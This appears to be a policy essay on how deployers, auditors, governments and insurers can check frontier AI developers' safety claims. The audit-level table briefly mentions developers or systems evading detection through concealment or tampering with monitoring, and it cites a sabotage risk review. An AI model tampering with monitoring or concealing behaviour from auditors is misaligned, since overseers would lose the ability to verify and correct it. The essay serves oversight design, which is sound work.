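Suppose the bank gets 12 bad answers to 300 questions, or 4%, and the figure in the system card is 1%. If the true rate for the bank's questions were 1%, it would get 12 or more bad answers less than once in 10,000 tests. So luck is a poor explanation, and the bank should find out whether its product, its questions or its marking differs from the developer's. If the bank had read the card first, it might have blamed the awkward questions and dropped them.

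Scientists call this kind of commitment preregistration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for people who audit AI developers because it is accepted practice in science. It adds little work once a deployer has decided to test, but has no effect if the deployer doesn't test. Regulators could require a test, much as Lloyd's expects syndicates to have their own view of the price, but some deployers would then run tests that never change a decision.

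### Finding out who learned first

If many deployers recorded their estimates in this way, a regulator could collect and average them. Averaging works badly just after a change that only a few people have noticed. *Insurance Supervision under Climate Change* (Vansteenberghe, 2025) proposes a method for insurance supervisors that gives more weight to whoever noticed first.

In the model, climate change suddenly makes extreme losses more likely. Reinsurers, which normally see claims from many insurers, withdraw from the market, so each insurer has only its own claims to learn from. Yearly losses follow a Pareto distribution, which suits quantities that are occasionally enormous. If the smallest loss is 1, then

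chance of a loss greater than x = (1/x)^α

A lower α makes extreme losses more likely. The chance of a loss greater than 10 is 0.1% when α is 3, and 1% when α is 2.

Nobody ever observes α, so the supervisor can't rank insurers by how accurate they have been. Instead, it looks for "pioneers", whose estimates the others later move towards. Each year it asks three questions about each insurer:

1. Has the gap between this insurer's estimate and the average of the others' estimates shrunk?
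2. Did the others change course more than this insurer did?
3. What share of the combined change was theirs? That share determines the insurer's weight.

For example, insurer A estimates α at 2.0, while B and C estimate it at 3.0. A year later, A's estimate is unchanged, but B and C have lowered theirs to 2.6. Because only B and C changed their estimates, the supervisor gives A all the weight and estimates α at 2.0. A simple average of the new estimates would be 2.4, which would make a loss greater than 10 seem 2.5 times less likely.

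Vansteenberghe tested the method mainly in simulations with two to 20 insurers. The method beat averages, medians and other standard approaches from the first year the supervisor could use it. It had this advantage only for rare, extreme losses, where an insurer that suffers one learns from it before the others do. For risks that follow a bell curve, simple averaging was at least as good.

The method fails if most insurers don't learn, because nobody moves towards the one that has learned. It can't correct a bias that all of them share. It also fails if they face different dangers, such as coastal floods for one and drought for another, because their estimates describe different things. Vansteenberghe adds that insurers may invest less in their own expertise if the supervisor will publish what they know.

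A more basic problem with using the method for followers or deployers is that they can see someone else's estimate. The simulated insurers don't use one another's estimates, so when they converge, they have learned the same thing from separate evidence. On a London slip, followers can see the lead's price, and if they moved towards it without checking, the lead would look like a pioneer however wrong its price was. Similarly, if deployers revised their estimates after reading a system card, the method would reward whoever had started closest to the developer's figure. The method therefore needs estimates that people made before they saw anyone else's.

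### Repeating a test or trying a different one

Deployers can't run tests that require a model without safeguards, so they need outsiders who can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes confirming a developer's tests from applying other methods. Confirmation can mean repeating the tests, reviewing their design, or reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision.

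| What the outsider does | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the developer's tests | Mistakes in running or scoring them, and results that depend on small changes in wording | Dangers the tests don't cover |
| Reviews the design of the tests | Tests that measure the wrong thing, such as puzzle-solving instead of real hacking ability | Mistakes in running them |
| Reviews the reasoning | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
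| Applies its own methods | Dangers the developer didn't consider | Dangers its own methods don't cover |

Suppose a developer's evaluation misses 30% of dangerous flaws, 10% because of mistakes in running the tests and 20% because the tests don't cover them. Repeating the tests without mistakes would find the first group but leave 20% undetected. Adding a different method that catches only half of all flaws, whatever their type, would leave 15% undetected.

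Repeating an evaluation is still the most direct way to check a reported number. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors commonly focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. But it can be hard to get a nearly identical model and the exact questions and scoring rules, and models don't always give the same answer twice.

The Forum also counts outsiders who lend a developer staff or specialist knowledge as third-party assessors. They may improve the developer's tests, but they don't necessarily give a second opinion. So if a deployer reads that outsiders "took part" in an evaluation, it needs to know what they did. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and under its report, they decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to let them examine.

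### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outsiders with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They set out four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
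|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
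| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels weren't yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

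An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. It may approve the best-known product without examining a riskier internal model, or approve safeguards that the developer changes a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at whole companies, and want certificates to lapse when an important assumption stops being true. A bank relying on a certificate would then find out that it was out of date.

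A $500,000 audit costs each deployer only $500 if 1,000 deployers share it. But the proposal doesn't cover companies that only deploy other companies' models, and it calls for separate assessments of high-risk uses.

### Who lets the evaluators in

Outside evaluators can test a model before release only if its developer lets them, at least where testing is voluntary. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks for testing. Evaluators also often share a single connection to the model, which limits how many questions they can ask.

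Limits on questions and testing time can make a test almost worthless. Suppose four evaluators equally share a limit of 1,000 questions a day, and a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 questions. In five days, each evaluator can ask 1,250 questions, which gives it a 12% chance of seeing the failure. In four weeks, it would have a 50% chance. If the evaluator missed the failure, the developer could truthfully say after either test that the evaluator had found nothing.

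Personal ties can also raise doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from leading AI companies. People in the field told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified evaluators.

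One remedy is for somebody other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator, as in the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including insurers, regulators, an industry-wide levy and companies that use AI in high-stakes work. A 0.1% levy on an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough for 100 audits at $1 million each. Voluntary payments from deployers would be less reliable because each could leave the others to pay. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular scheme because there is little evidence on how well each works.

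Evaluators could also be guaranteed a minimum of time, questions and model versions. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the evaluator could count that against it, as financial auditors can. Contracts could settle the right to publish before anyone knows the results. The developer could then correct factual errors and remove dangerous details, but not suppress the conclusion. METR once read the full version of a document from Anthropic and said publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

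Competitors could also evaluate each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done this, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies do the same. Competitors have the skill and can fund the work themselves, but they also have an interest in finding fault with a rival and learning its secrets.

Current policy is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before those standards exist. A coalition had asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent,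 in a letter that the campaign group ARI (2026) published in September.

### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money or future business. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Deployers benefited even if they never heard of the tests. But a government evaluator without a legal right to test still needs the developer's permission.

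Three bills before the US Congress, or in preparation for it, would change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who would do the testing:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.
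- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties, and it is still a discussion draft. Its House backers published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers will probably have released several new generations of models by then.

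Deployers could also come to rely on government approval instead of making their own judgement, as foreign aviation regulators did with the FAA's certificate. A deployer might take approval to mean that a model is safe for giving mortgage advice, when the evaluators had mainly tested whether it would help with weapons or hacking.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should control the oversight of AI. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for private evaluators that could gain business from this arrangement. The UK institute's record suggests that a well-funded government body can do the work too.

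### Making the developer pay for mistakes

A developer could share deployers' losses, much as a lead insurer or a lead bank keeps part of the risk. It might promise that fewer than 1% of a model's answers in a certain use will be harmful, and pay part of the cost if that is wrong.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a flaw that would cost 50 deployers £1 million each, and that a £2 million test would certainly find it. The test would save the deployers an expected £15 million. If the developer bears none of their losses, the test only protects its reputation. If it bears 20% of them, the test saves it an expected £3 million, which is more than the test costs.

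The terms of a developer's promise to compensate a bank would be informative, because a developer with private doubts would presumably promise less. But the promise is less reassuring if the developer can pass the risk on to someone else, or if the damage could exceed what it can pay. The two sides could also argue for years over whether the model or the bank's instructions caused a bad answer. And a bank that expects compensation has less reason to test the model for itself.

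Legislators could instead impose a stake on developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would give developers more reason to look for such behaviour, though it might not compensate a deployer whose own business suffered.

### Insurers as a check

An insurer that covers many deployers may pay for a test that none of them would buy alone. If a £50,000 test would save each deployer £10,000, no deployer has a reason to buy it, but an insurer that bears the losses of 20 deployers would save £200,000.

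Insurers can also influence which models their clients choose. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and cite a proposed underwriting standard from AIUC, a company that specialises in AI insurance. Two of the paper's authors work there. Some insurers have instead excluded AI-related harm from their policies. An exclusion may make a client more careful, but it doesn't help the client identify which model is safer.

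In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms for 300 days, with and without AI insurance, using a language model to make the firms' decisions. With insurance, 84% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% without it, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. The averages come from only three pairs of runs.

The simulation shows how insurance can absorb losses, but not whether insurers make their clients more careful. Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so being insured didn't make firms take more risks, as it might in reality. The higher adoption rate also meant about 28 more firms were using AI, so a flaw in a popular model could reach more of them.

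Insurers may also rely on one another's judgement. If they all give discounts for a certificate from the same auditor, the auditor's mistakes will affect their prices as well as their clients' choices, much as a shared catastrophe model can mislead many insurers at once.

### Sharing reports of failures

If each of 50 deployers sees the same failure about once a year, each will probably treat it as a one-off. Together they would see about one a week, enough to suggest a common cause. To recognise the pattern, they would need reports of which model and settings were in use and what happened.

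Voluntary reporting is likely to produce too few reports, because the company that reports a failure bears the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents publicly, in which outside auditors would help with the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told Curi that such efforts were good but depended on companies' goodwill.

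California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful models that cover incident reporting, transparency and safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Aviation offers some support for compulsory reporting. Brundage and colleagues credit its strong safety record partly to mandatory incident reports, but aviation also has design approvals and other protections, so it is unclear how much the reports alone contribute.

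Public reports can help attackers too. If a deployer finds a way around a model's safeguards, it may be better to tell the developer and other deployers privately, and to publish the details once there is a fix. With a fixed deadline for publication, the developer couldn't keep the problem secret indefinitely.

### Many testers or a few

Many small deployers lack the skill to run a useful test. If each has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw in the opening example, at least one of 50 will find it 39% of the time, slightly less often than five specialists with a 10% chance each. At £50,000 per test, the five specialists would cost £250,000, or £5,000 for each of the 50 deployers. So small deployers would usually do better to pool their money than to test the shared model themselves.

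Giving more people deep access also creates a security risk. If each tester has a 1% chance of letting a version without safeguards leak, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five testers and 39% with 50. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions such as having auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

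Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. His company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

These costs are a reason to give deep access to a few specialists while deployers test their own products. But everyone could then follow the specialists instead. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations that specialise in evaluating the safety of leading AI models. If one auditor approves most of those models, the problems it misses will affect even deployers that chose different models to spread their risk.

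Whoever assigns the auditors could reduce this dependence by rotating them and giving each model two auditors with different methods. In the opening example, two independent tests would have a 19% chance of finding the flaw, while an auditor that repeated its own test would still have a 10% chance.
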